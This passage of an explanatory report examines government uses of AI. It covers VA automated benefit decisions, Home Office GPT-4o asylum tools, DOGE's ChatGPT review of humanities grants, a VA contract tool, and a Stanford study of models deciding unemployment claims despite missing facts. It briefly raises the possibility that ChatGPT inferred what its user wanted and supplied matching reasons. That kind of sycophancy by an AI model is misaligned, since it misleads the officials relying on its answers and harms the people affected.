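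VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of an estimated 8,100 benefits that the system granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2% led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. Task & Purpose describes one family's claim after a death from heart disease, for which the system wrongly approved payments of $22,692 within two days.

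The system was much worse at explaining its decisions. In at least 8,000 cases, the decision or the letter failed to meet the legal requirements for describing the evidence. Most of the decisions listed only the death certificate, even when the system might have used other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the veteran's spouse. At least 7,000 notices also omitted favourable findings, such as that the veteran had qualifying service. The VA generally has to honour such findings if it looks at the case again, so a widow who never receives them in writing may find it harder to defend her benefit later.

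Checking only whether the VA had paid the right people would have missed nearly all of this. The VA's own quality checks had that weakness. For automated decisions, reviewers checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly and whether the grant was right, but not whether the letter contained everything the law requires. Reviewers of manual decisions had a more demanding checklist.

The VA had also known about part of the problem since April 2020, a month before it began using the system, when an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office closed the report that month, apparently because the letter would also mention the application. The inspector general checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found that similar errors were still occurring. The VA accepted one of the three recommendations fully and the other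 two with reservations, and it is moving to a new platform.

The audit also does not fully support what officials have told Congress. Devlin said that "the automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Her statement about denials is consistent with the audit, but her statement about decisions is true only if she meant disability claims. Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, was more precise, telling the July hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The PACT Act required the VA to explain how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan the VA sent to Congress did not disclose that some survivors' claims are already automated from end to end.

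Thomas cites this audit in his testimony, but he did not test Automated Decision Support himself. He worries mainly about generative AI, which writes new text. Even its designers may not fully understand how it produces an answer, so claims staff could struggle to spot errors and veterans could struggle to appeal. This concern applies less to a keyword scan or a set of fixed rules, which programmers can trace step by step. It will matter more if the VA carries out its plans. The department expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication", so a rater would start from a proposed answer as well as a summary.

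Thomas also notes that the VA has fully implemented only 28 of the 43 recommendations that the GAO has made about the disability programme since 2021. But Orto, speaking for the Veterans of Foreign Wars in *PACT Act Implementation*, accepts automation as an aid, provided that a qualified employee reviews its output and somebody independent tests it.

### The Home Office's asylum pilots

British asylum officials interview each claimant, which can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more, and then decide whether they qualify for protection. At the end of 2024, 90,686 cases were waiting for a first decision, and most people wait at least six months, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*.

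The Home Office has built two tools to speed this up, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript into a short document. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. An official deciding Dawit's case might use the first to remind herself what he said about his arrest, and the second to find out how Ethiopian police treat people like him.

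The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots run in 2024. In each pilot, some caseworkers used an AI tool while a comparison group worked as usual. Both groups logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
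| Cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

If these savings held across the 90,686 waiting cases and didn't overlap, they would total an hour per case, or about 57 years of full-time work. The department has not shown that the tools save money overall, and according to its evaluation, judging that would require a larger sample.

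The 23 minutes is a 32% saving, so reviewing a transcript must have taken about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Some caseworkers said they used the summaries to refresh their memory when they returned to a case. That may be how they saved the time, and it would be harmless. But they may also have read less of the transcript, which could lead them to miss evidence. The evaluation did not measure how much of the transcript they read.

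The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample from each group, and similar proportions passed. But it doesn't give the sample's size, and the summarisation pilot was too small to rule out modest harm. Suppose 10% of decisions are normally poor and the tool raises this to 13%. Even if the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, they would have had only about a one in eight chance of detecting the difference.

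A bigger problem with the finding is that technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested GPT-4o together with a full human check, and the 23 minutes saved doesn't account for the specialists' time. The results don't show what happens when caseworkers receive the faulty summaries too.

Critics often mention that 23% of users, or six of the 26 who responded, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42%, or 11 people, said the summary gave them the right amount of information. Context reports this as less than half saying the information was correct, which is a different and more serious complaint. Some caseworkers wanted references to the transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot simple. The policy-search tool did better. Users found its answers sufficient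 for 82% of their queries, and only two of the 39 respondents lacked confidence in its accuracy.

The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries, and none thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people affected by automation bias usually don't realise it. The Home Office could instead have given caseworkers some summaries with a known omission and checked whether they noticed. The evaluation also had too few cases to compare outcomes for most nationalities, and it did not follow cases to appeal, where judges might have found mistakes that the internal reviewers missed. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries may be less accurate when the claimant's first language isn't English. This is true of a large share of asylum seekers, but the Home Office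 did not report separate pilot results for them.

The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits, including the pilots' small size and unrepresentative teams. It recommended fixing the tools' known problems before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards. In *Asylum*, an earlier answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed to the methods.

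### What happened after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers have had the policy-search tool since July 2025, less than three months after the evaluation appeared. The summarisation tool followed on 27 April 2026. Norris told Parliament the next day that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document.

Campaigners dispute how much protection this gives. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original source. Both statements could be true, because an official can read Dawit's whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it line by line with the summary. If she reads carefully, she should still find his explanation about the calendar, but she may not read carefully under pressure to decide more cases.

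The Home Office continued to check some summaries after the rollout, and its experts examined 203 from April to July 2026. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there.

These figures are hard to turn into an error rate because the department has not explained how the two stages relate. If the second stage re-examined summaries that reviewers already doubted, the 30 confirmed failures are 15% of the sample. If it examined summaries that had passed the first stage, about 75 of the 203 (37%) failed at one of the two stages. Even 15% is higher than the pilot's 9%, though the reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. In live use, nobody removes the other faulty summaries before caseworkers see them.

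Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against these tools, objects that the experts checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points, however many cases there are. The small share matters more for the people whose cases were not checked. If the sample was representative and every case had a summary, a failure rate of 15% would mean more than 10,000 faulty summaries in four months, of which the Home Office would have identified about 30.

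The policy-search tool now gets less scrutiny. In April 2026 Norris said experts were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed the testing had stopped. Caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox, but they can only report errors they notice. An outdated or incomplete account of conditions in one country could affect many claimants from that country in the same way.

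The system as a whole has not become faster since the rollout. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases may all have changed, so these figures don't show that the tools slowed decisions. But if claims wait for months, saving a caseworker an hour may do little to get people an answer sooner.

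Claimants could catch some of the errors themselves. Dawit would see that his explanation was missing, but he doesn't get the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell him that it used one. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* also reports that the department has refused to publish the prompts (the instructions that determine what the model includes) and has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments. Sending each claimant the summary to correct would take time, especially if somebody had to translate it, but claimants know the facts of their cases best.

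In a March 2026 opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the barristers concluded that failing to tell claimants about the tools is probably unlawful. They also warned that an official who relies on a summary may fail to consider relevant evidence, which could make the decision itself unlawful. No court seems to have ruled on the tools yet, and claimants who don't know that the department used AI in their cases are unlikely to sue over it.

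An independent inspection may come sooner. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work, asked Open Rights Group for more information in October 2026 while choosing inspection topics for the next year. The inspector had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied". The Home Office replied that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

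Refused claimants can appeal to a tribunal, but the judge may also start with a machine-made summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, can use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases and summarise the evidence. They may not use it to analyse evidence, and they remain responsible for their decisions. If Copilot also left out Dawit's explanation, the judge could start with the same false impression as the caseworker. However, judges can also use Copilot to check whether a draft decision covers all the evidence, and Dawit's lawyer can point to his answer in the transcript if she knows that he lost because of the dates.

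## The use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants

In March 2025, two members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to find humanities grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). They read only short descriptions of the grants in a spreadsheet. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds books, archives, museum exhibits and documentaries. In early April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million.

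Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued, and Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the review from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The government had first given the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. It handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

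### From spreadsheet to cancellation

The NEH normally awards grants slowly. Panels of experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, a national council advises, and the chair decides. The agency almost never cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about 20 years, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and in the examples he recalled, the grantee had broken the grant's terms.

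On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed, but his order did not define DEI. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium or low for its connection with DEI, "environmental justice" or "gender ideology", or as N/A if they saw none. They had not cancelled any grants by 12 March, when Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders. Before joining the administration, neither man had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects.

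Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He says he later discarded this list, but McMahon counted the keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to select grants.

Fox then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had marked N/A. According to the plaintiffs' brief, American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he submitted 1,162 descriptions. With each, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how the model understood it.

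Fox put the "Yes" answers into a new spreadsheet, with ChatGPT's explanations in a column headed "DEI Rationale". He added the grants that staff had linked to DEI, including some they had rated only medium or low. For the added grants, the column contained only a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. The combined list of 1,057 grants therefore includes both ChatGPT's selections and those based on the staff's ratings. Fox and Cavanaugh then cancelled nearly all the remaining grants from the Biden years too.

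| What happened to the grant | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Linked to DEI by NEH staff, then cancelled | 355 |
| Marked N/A by staff, linked to DEI by ChatGPT, then cancelled | 700 |
| Linked to DEI by neither, but cancelled | 420 |
| Kept | 40 |

The first two figures are estimates that assume the 1,162 descriptions covered every grant staff had marked N/A and no others. If that assumption is right, ChatGPT answered "Yes" to about 60% of the descriptions of projects in which staff had seen no connection with DEI.

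### One anthology

One of these grants was for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an English translation of short stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to the grant description, the stories were in Yiddish and Russian and dealt with how to bear witness, remember the victims and go on living after such destruction. ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights themes of witnessing, memory and resilience.

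That explanation is a fair summary of the description, with nothing made up, so someone checking it for hallucinations would have passed it. But it includes no reason why such a book counts as DEI.

The anthology of translated short stories counts as DEI if the term covers anything about the experience of a minority, but not if it means policies such as diversity training or hiring preferences. Trump's order was closer to the narrower meaning, because it told agencies to identify grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities. Fox's question used a much looser phrase, "relate at all". A book attacking diversity training also relates to DEI, so even a perfect answer to his question would not have shown whether the order covered a grant.

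Fox also gave ChatGPT no option to answer that the description was too short, or that the result depended on the definition of DEI. He did not tell it that a "Yes" could end the project. Cancelling grants requires a stricter test than a librarian needs to apply the subject heading "DEI", because a wrong heading wastes only a few minutes of a reader's time.

The description left out most of what the NEH would have considered when it awarded the grant, such as the expert reviewers' opinions and the translation's value to scholars. It also didn't show whether the grantee had broken the grant's terms, the usual ground for cancelling. Fox and Cavanaugh could have looked these things up, but they did not open the applications or visit project websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions "thorough".

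Many other answers were weaker. ChatGPT linked DEI to a museum of ornamental metalwork, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and the restoration of a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period. It accurately summarised a study of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, then added "#DEI" without connecting the two.

### Choosing grants or justifying cuts

There is evidence that DOGE used ChatGPT to choose which grants to cancel. Fox testified that he wanted to "isolate" more grants to cancel. Staff had cleared the anthology, but ChatGPT's "Yes" put it on the DEI list. Cavanaugh confirmed that DOGE would not keep any grant related to DEI. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one "Yes" that he had examined and rejected.

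Other evidence suggests that DOGE already wanted the cuts and used ChatGPT to supply reasons. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. It showed about $322 million remaining, which Cavanaugh said "can presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". Fox said he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, which means he asked it to argue for a connection rather than test neutrally for one. The full prompt, in the exhibit list of the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, also told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", an instruction that could only affect how the reasons were worded.

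The grants that got a "No" help distinguish between the two uses. If ChatGPT had been choosing which grants to cancel, a "No" should have protected them. But by the estimates above, DOGE cancelled about 420 of the 460 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI, or nine in ten. It also cancelled nearly all the cleared grants that got a "Yes".

A "Yes" from ChatGPT removed a grant's small chance of being kept. If the 700 grants had got a "No" and DOGE had kept them at the same rate as the others, it would have kept about 60 more. This estimate may be too high, because the grants DOGE kept were mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

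Grantees did not see ChatGPT's reasons either. They received a form letter dated 1 April, which said that each grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked compliance. The letter did not mention DEI. Grantees could not have known that a one-sentence answer from ChatGPT had put their projects on a list, so they could not have pointed out errors in it.

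McDonald did see the reasons, though nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He noticed that some of them identified no connection with DEI, and in an email on 1 April he recommended that DOGE let those projects continue, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation and sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. A human reviewer had spotted the bad answers but had no real power to overrule the people who wanted to use them, so automation bias doesn't explain this failure.

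Using ChatGPT probably saved DOGE time. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions would have needed almost five weeks. DOGE went from its first meeting with the NEH to mass cancellation in about three weeks. A spreadsheet with a separate reason beside each grant also makes it look as if somebody considered the grants one by one.

### What the court decided

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced discretionary spending. It said McDonald had made the final decisions, as he testified, and that the government doesn't have to subsidise every kind of speech. It also argued that a dispute over cancelled grants was a contract matter and belonged in a different court.

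McMahon rejected all of this and found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to fund projects to the NEH's chair, acting with the advice of its council, and no statute gives DOGE any power over NEH grants. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory. This part of the ruling would apply equally if Fox had read every application and not used ChatGPT.

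She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message and set lawful priorities for future grants, but the NEH pays private scholars to express their own ideas, and the government may not take that money away because it dislikes a viewpoint. She treated DEI as a viewpoint. It is hard to argue that DOGE was indifferent to opinions, because it publicly announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Fox's prompt, though, arguably asked about a topic, since the book attacking diversity training would also have got a "Yes". McMahon held separately that DOGE could not penalise grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration.

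Her remaining ground was the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She wrote that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation showed it had linked a grant to DEI solely because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic. Fox agreed with some of these explanations under oath. He said a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to stop ChatGPT discriminating by sex, he replied that it "didn't matter".

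McMahon rejected the idea that ChatGPT was to blame for any discrimination, calling it "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so it was responsible for them, just as a lawyer is responsible for fake citations that a chatbot puts in his brief. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to draw out context and inform the rationale. That doesn't help the government much, because it makes people more clearly responsible for choosing which grants to cancel.

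The ruling leaves open most questions an agency might have about using AI. Some of the plaintiffs had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, roughly those that ignore relevant facts or lack a sensible explanation. Under that law, the court might have had to decide whether an official can rely on a one-sentence ChatGPT answer about a short grant description. McMahon did not rule on that claim because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. She did not decide whether using an undefined category or an unchecked answer is unlawful in itself, and she did not prohibit agencies from using language models to review grants.

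The judge permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the cancellations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* reports that the government also may not move the money to other purposes. It is unclear whether the government has appealed. Just after the ruling, the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that the government's plans were not yet known. The American Historical Association's timeline of the case ends with the ruling, and the only appeal it lists is one the associations filed in August 2025 over claims the court had dismissed.

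### Whether a better model would have helped

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and given reasons to match. Language models sometimes agree with their users too readily, but she cites no test showing that this happened here. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers. Fox asked whether the descriptions related "at all", and almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture, identity or access. McMahon also mentions hallucination, but the explanations she quotes mostly describe the projects accurately and stretch the meaning of "inclusion" to cover them.

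A better model might not have linked the Boston Pops to DEI. But it could not have determined which meaning of DEI Fox intended, and the yes-or-no format left no room to flag the ambiguity. Better answers would also have saved few grants, because DOGE cancelled most of those that got a "No".

Defining DEI in the prompt would have made the answers more consistent, but they would have depended on the definition. Fox testified that he had looked for projects "inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". Given that definition, a good model should still have flagged the anthology, as instructed, but would probably have cleared the metalwork museum. The list would have been more accurate by Fox's standard but no more lawful, because even a reliable filter for projects about Jewish or Black people selects them by religion or race.

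The anthology would have passed under a narrow definition that covered only projects running DEI programmes. But NEH staff, who knew the field, had already reviewed these grants more carefully than ChatGPT could have from the spreadsheet, and had marked them N/A. Fox saw their ratings before he wrote the prompt and treated N/A as a reason to look again.

The full application files would have told him more about each project's quality and plans. But neither he nor ChatGPT was judging quality, so the files would have mattered only if he had asked a different question, such as whether the grantee had done the promised work. A language model might help answer that by comparing a progress report with the original plan, listing any missing items and passing the file to a grants officer. The NEH could test the model's accuracy on old files, because a claim like "the report is four months late" is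 either true or false. It can't test in the same way whether a model has correctly identified DEI until somebody defines the term.

ChatGPT is partly to blame for the bad explanations, but bears very little blame for the cancellations. The strongest criticism of using it is that it made a weak process easier to carry out. Without it, Fox would have had to write roughly 700 reasons himself or cancel the grants without giving any, and either might have made the lack of real review more obvious to McDonald.

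### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used a language model to review contracts at the VA. ProPublica reported in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) that Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, built a tool to find contracts the department could do without. The tool labelled these contracts "munchable". Like "DEI", "munchable" needed a careful definition, because whether the VA can manage without a contractor depends on what its own staff can do, and a contract doesn't contain that information.

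The tool also read too little of each contract, only about the first 10,000 characters. It made a kind of factual mistake that was less prominent in the NEH answers, such as valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Better software could have fixed this by taking the values from purchasing records instead of asking a language model to find them in the text, but correct values would still not have shown which contracts hospitals needed.

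ProPublica found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. Officials might have chosen those contracts for other reasons, so the overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia acknowledged that the tool had made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

The VA inspector general's review of September 2026 traced errors concerning the department's contracts to a dashboard and to staff, so those errors are not evidence that the language model failed. To blame the model for a particular cancellation, one would need to know that it had flagged the contract, that its reason was wrong, and that the official who cancelled the contract had relied on it. The NEH spreadsheets show that ChatGPT's explanations appeared unchanged in DOGE's lists, but a VA cancellation that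 followed a flag from the tool does not prove that the official relied on it.

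## Language models tested on unemployment claims with missing facts

DOGE's prompt to ChatGPT about humanities grants did not allow it to answer that a description was too short to judge. Officials who decide unemployment claims often have to say that they need more information. In April 2026, Afane and colleagues at Stanford University published a study of whether language models respond this way when they should. They worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits, left at least one necessary fact out of 56% of them, and tested four AI systems on all 250.

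### Why claims wait for facts

American states pay unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in Colorado. A worker files a claim and explains why the job ended, and the state asks the employer for its version. An official called an adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough to qualify and whether he was to blame for losing the job. The earnings check is mostly arithmetic, and a layoff that the employer doesn't dispute needs little investigation. Cases are harder when the worker quit or the employer fired him for misconduct, because the two accounts often conflict or leave out facts the adjudicator needs to apply the law.

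A man who quit his job may mention in passing that his shift was understaffed. If this made the work unsafe, he may have had a good legal reason to leave, so the adjudicator has to ask him for details, wait for his reply, and perhaps ask the employer too. This can take weeks. Knowing what to ask takes skill, and many Colorado adjudicators keep their own spreadsheets of questions to copy and adapt.

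During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that states made on time fell from 90% to 52%. Afane and colleagues say the main bottleneck was fact-finding rather than the capacity to process claims. Delays have outlasted the pandemic in some states. In Massachusetts, only about half of claimants were getting benefits within 30 days in July 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *DUA Director, State Labor Secy. takes Boston 25 inside system*. The federal benchmark is to pay 93% of claims on time. The head of the state's unemployment office said her staff have to go back to both the worker and the employer when their answers don't match. Staff also have to verify identity and wages, so missing facts about the job loss explain only part of the delay.

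Using a language model to request missing facts at the start of a claim could save the claimant weeks, though the process would appear even faster if the model produced a decision without those facts.

### A pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour

In one of the study's cases, a worker quit on 15 May, within a week of a pay cut from $35 an hour to $25. The employer said the cut was permanent and blamed budget constraints. The going rate for the job in the area was $32 to $38.

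Colorado's rules require that the pay cut was unreasonable, and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Many people would approve this claim without checking those conditions, since she lost 29% of her hourly pay and ended up well below the local rate. Under the state's guide, adjudicators judge whether a cut was unreasonable by considering whether the employer singled the worker out or cut the pay of everyone in the same class, economic conditions, the employer's finances, and whether workers in a similar position accepted the cut.

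The file contains very little of this information. The employer cites "budget constraints" but gives no figures to support the claim. The file has nothing about other workers and no record of an objection. She may have protested the day she heard about the new rate, or worked several shifts at it without complaint and then left for another reason.

Any of these facts could change the result. The cut is harder to call unreasonable if the employer was close to bankruptcy, reduced everyone's pay by the same share and kept the rest of its staff, and easier if hers was the only pay reduced. An adjudicator therefore needs to ask both sides before deciding. Officials should agree that the file doesn't contain enough information for a decision, however they interpret "unreasonable".

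### What the models did by default

The 250 questions cover quitting, misconduct, availability for work and other parts of Colorado law. Some are about a legal provision in general, and others are about whether a particular person qualifies. The researchers wrote complete scenarios and then removed one to four critical facts from some of them, leaving 139 incomplete questions and 111 complete ones.

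The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and two Google products, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads. All four used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The collection held Colorado's statutes and regulations and the guidance the state's adjudicators use, so none of the systems had to rely on what it had learned about Colorado law in training.

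The researchers ran the systems with a standard prompt and later with detailed instructions to defer when a critical fact was missing.

| System | Complete questions, standard prompt | Incomplete questions, standard prompt | Complete questions, with instructions | Incomplete questions, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
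| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

An answer to an incomplete question counted as right only if the system replied that it could not yet decide. With the standard prompt, the systems got 84% to 90% of the complete questions right but only 8% to 30% of the incomplete ones. A program that replied "inconclusive" to everything would have scored 56% overall, slightly better than GPT 5.2's 54% and well above the other systems.

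Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. GPT 5.2 deferred 70% of the time when four facts were missing. Single gaps were much harder to spot, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each recognised only 7% of them. This is worrying because files with a single gap look most like complete files, and a busy official checking the output might also miss the gap.

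The standard prompt partly caused these results. It described each system as an expert on Colorado unemployment law, asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph, and did not mention that the facts might be insufficient. The results measure what the models do when asked to decide, not whether they can identify missing facts. They are still useful because an official with many claims to process might well write a similar prompt.

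### Why telling a model to defer is not enough

Under the detailed instructions, the models had to check each requirement in the statute without assuming unstated facts. If critical information was absent, they had to answer "Inconclusive" and name the missing fact. However, the researchers told them to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough, unless the question stated otherwise, so that these routine checks would not distract from the main legal issue.

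The share of incomplete questions that GPT 5.2 recognised rose from 30% to 90%, but its score on complete questions fell from 85% to 68%. It got about 83 more incomplete questions right and about 19 more complete ones wrong.

The likely reason is that an instruction to defer makes a model more likely to defer without making it much better at telling a critical gap from a harmless one. Official guidance lists considerations for many kinds of case, so almost every file leaves some of them unaddressed. Colorado's guidance on pay cuts, for example, includes a rule about lost overtime. The employer in the case above cut the basic hourly rate, so a file that doesn't mention overtime might still be complete. A model told to defer could still stop to ask about overtime.

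Afane and colleagues present this as a general trade-off between deciding and deferring, but in their results only GPT 5.2 had a large loss on complete questions. Gemini 3 lost two percentage points on them, or about two questions. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both complete and incomplete questions, but it still missed more than half of the gaps.

Whether GPT 5.2's trade-off was worthwhile depends on the consequences of each mistake. A needless question delays payment, a premature refusal withholds it until the claimant wins an appeal, and a premature approval may lead to a demand for repayment. Most agencies should probably prefer needless questions, but asking them about a large share of clear claims would add to the delays the agency bought the model to reduce.

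The researchers also tested five established methods for getting GPT 5.2 to reason more carefully, such as having it work step by step, criticise its own answer, or stage a debate between several copies of itself. With these methods and the same instructions, GPT 5.2 recognised only 49% to 64% of the incomplete questions, compared with 90% with the instructions alone, though it did better on complete ones. The paper doesn't explain the drop. It fits the finding in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain, and reasoning at length may give a model more opportunity to justify making a decision. When the researchers added explicit instructions to look for gaps, GPT 5.2 recognised 84% to 96% of the incomplete questions with these methods, but its scores on complete ones fell to between 50% and 74%.

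### A checklist before the decision

The team's own method is called SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It separates the question of whether there is enough information from the question of who should win. If *R* is the set of legal requirements that apply to a case and *F* is the set of facts in the file, the gap *G* is

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *r* is not satisfied by *F*}

and the system should decide only when *G* is empty. Taken literally, this formula would prevent it from ever refusing a claim, because a worker who plainly accepted the pay cut also fails to satisfy a requirement. The written description is more sensible. It counts a requirement as a gap when the file doesn't address it, or addresses it only partly, and it stops the decision only if the gap is critical.

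SPEC first retrieves the passages of law and guidance that apply to the question, in their exact wording. It then uses three "agents", which are separate runs of the same language model with different instructions.

The first run writes a checklist of the statute's requirements, the factors in the guidance, and what earlier court cases established. It does not assess whether the claimant meets any of the items. For the pay cut, the checklist would include "the reduction was unreasonable" and "the claimant objected".

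In another run, the model compares the list with the file. For each item, it either quotes the passage that satisfies the requirement or marks the item as unaddressed and judges whether the gap is critical. Under its fairly strict rules, a requirement about how serious misconduct was needs facts about frequency, extent and intent, and a comparison needs actual numbers. A contradiction between worker and employer on a decisive point also counts as a gap.

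A supervising run then reviews the checklist and the comparison, and can overrule them. It checks whether a seemingly missing fact can reasonably be inferred from the others, and whether it would affect the outcome. If a critical fact is still missing, the system returns "inconclusive" and lists what the adjudicator needs to find out. Otherwise, it decides the claim.

In every run, the system treats a statement as true unless something in the file contradicts it, and infers nothing from missing information. So it would accept a statement that the pay cut was permanent, but would not assume that the worker failed to object just because no objection is recorded. Michigan's MiDAS, by contrast, treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding.

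Running on Sonnet 4.5, SPEC answered 89% of both the complete and the incomplete questions correctly. The researchers removed some of SPEC's parts to see which ones mattered.

| Version of SPEC | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts instead of prompts tailored to each question | 86% | 83% |
| One run does all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
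| Checklist and comparison merged | 85% | 73% |
| Comparison and supervision merged | 85% | 70% |

Afane and colleagues conclude that the supervisor contributes most, because merging it with the comparison produced the lowest score on incomplete questions. But the difference between 70% and 73% is about four questions out of 139, too few to rank the two mergers reliably. The table does show that a version with two runs did no better than a version with one, and that the gain appeared only when all three jobs were separate.

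The table also suggests that much of the improvement comes from writing the checklist, even without several runs. Sonnet 4.5 recognised 8% of incomplete questions with the standard prompt and 44% with detailed instructions. When it had to list and check the requirements in a single run, it recognised 75%. An agency that could not afford several runs for every claim might get much of the benefit from one.

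The method's balance depended on the model underneath. On Gemini 3, SPEC leaned towards deciding, and on GPT 5.2 it leaned towards deferring.

### How much the study establishes

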